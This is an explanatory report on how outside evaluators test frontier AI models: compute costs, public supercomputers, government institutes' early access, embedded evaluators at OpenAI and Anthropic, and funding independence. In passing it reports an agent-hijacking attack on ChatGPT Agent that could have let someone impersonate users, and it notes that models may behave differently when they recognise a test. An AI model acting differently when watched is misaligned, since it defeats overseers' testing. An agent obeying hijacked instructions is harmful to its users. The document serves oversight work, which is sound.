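Safety evaluators often need thousands of runs because they are looking for rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in one run out of 1,000, an evaluator needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. At £65 per run, it costs £195,000 to test one version of one model for one kind of behaviour. Developers can easily afford this, but a non-profit that has to buy its own compute may only be able to pay for a few dozen runs and miss the problem.

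### Public supercomputers

Governments have tried to narrow the gap by buying computers for researchers. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened fully in 2025, has about 5,400 Nvidia chips of the H100 generation. The EU's largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000. The US National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in 2024, instead pools computing from government agencies and companies. Several contributing companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, develop the models that outsiders most want to examine.

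| Computer | Chips, in H100-equivalents | Time to perform 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|
| University cluster (example) | 64 | 20 years |
| Isambard-AI | About 5,400 | 12 weeks |
| JUPITER | About 24,000 | 19 days |
| Colossus 2 | 1.5 million | 7 hours |

These times assume that each machine does nothing else, but the public ones serve many fields of science. Even JUPITER has less than 2% of Colossus 2's computing power. Public machines are big enough for serious research on open-weight models but far too small to keep a public rival at the frontier. The main problem for oversight is that outside researchers don't have the parameters of closed models, and a bigger public machine wouldn't provide them.

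### Governments with privileged access

Government institutes have got further by asking developers for access. OpenAI has voluntary agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. CAISI found two new security flaws and combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent. The attack worked about half the time and could have let someone control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate its user on other websites.

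The two institutes also tested Kimi K3 and published their results on 23 July 2026, a week after its launch. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the testers ran the closed models with their system-level safeguards off, which ordinary customers can't do.

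This comparison needed access that most researchers don't have. It is good evidence that public bodies can test a new model quickly and tell the public something useful. But ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to over 40%.

Researchers outside the United States can lose access altogether. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get licences before offering its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. A developer can't switch off an open-weight model that a researcher has already downloaded, so such models are valuable for long studies even when they are months behind the frontier.

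### What became of the embedded evaluators?

Testing a finished model also misses what happens inside the company before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that these tests couldn't have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and some risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures.

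Developers had already experimented with giving outsiders deeper access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examine their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks. They wrote a 61-page report for the company but agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

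Anthropic has delivered most of the "employee-like access" that it and OpenAI promised in September, but only to one evaluator, METR. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, by 15 October six METR employees had company computers, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. OpenAI signed narrower agreements with four organisations on 16 November.

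| Evaluator | What it can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Its findings, with narrow redactions that it can publicly question |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for four months | Two reports, from which OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information |
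| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings, though its main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI also agreed to let METR look for misbehaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, the fourth organisation, will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Access to staff is the weakest part of OpenAI's programme. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI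 replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something, which is a real protection, but readers still won't know what the employee said. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post on the thezvi blog, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the terms fall short of what Sam Altman promised. The published terms make that conclusion hard to dispute.

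Employees may also be afraid to talk. OpenAI dismissed three people in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were actually dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, an evaluator learns less from staff who think they could be fired for talking.

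### Can an evaluator be independent on borrowed compute?

Evaluators depend on developers in several ways, most obviously for money. Anthropic is paying its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, for the work. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding product, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better but didn't yet exist. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. As a major Anthropic customer, Accenture clearly doesn't meet that standard.

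METR comes much closer. It is funded by donations, refuses money from AI companies and no longer accepts donations from employees of frontier developers. But it uses "significant free tokens" from developers for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. In an earlier fundraising post, METR's head, writing as elizabethbarnes, listed free model access among the reasons METR was "not immune from conflicting incentives".

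Free compute is less corrupting than a fee because nobody at METR gets richer by using it, but it can still influence the work. A developer that supplies the compute can limit how many runs an evaluator makes, may be able to see which questions the evaluator is asking, and can withdraw the compute after a critical report. OpenAI provides the compute for Apollo's tests, so the amount it provides could determine whether Apollo finds a fault that appears once in 1,000 runs.

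An evaluator that relies on others for compute can report its findings honestly and still have too little control over what it tests. A contract can easily fix part of this problem by setting the amount of compute in advance, guaranteeing it for the whole assessment, and letting the evaluator publish how much it requested and received.

Pooled funding would go further. OpenAI and Anthropic together are spending roughly $79 billion on compute in 2026. A 0.1% levy on that would raise about $79 million, enough to rent about 4,500 H100s all year at $2 an hour each, nearly as many chips as Isambard-AI has. Evaluators could then run open-weight models on their own chips and pay the normal price to use closed ones.

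Funding alone would not give an evaluator access to frontier systems. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who examines them, and both arrangements are voluntary. The EU AI Act, however, allows the European Commission to demand access to a general-purpose model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. METR already advises the Commission's AI Office under a small contract. Commission-appointed experts would not need the developer's invitation, but they would still need enough compute to use their access well.
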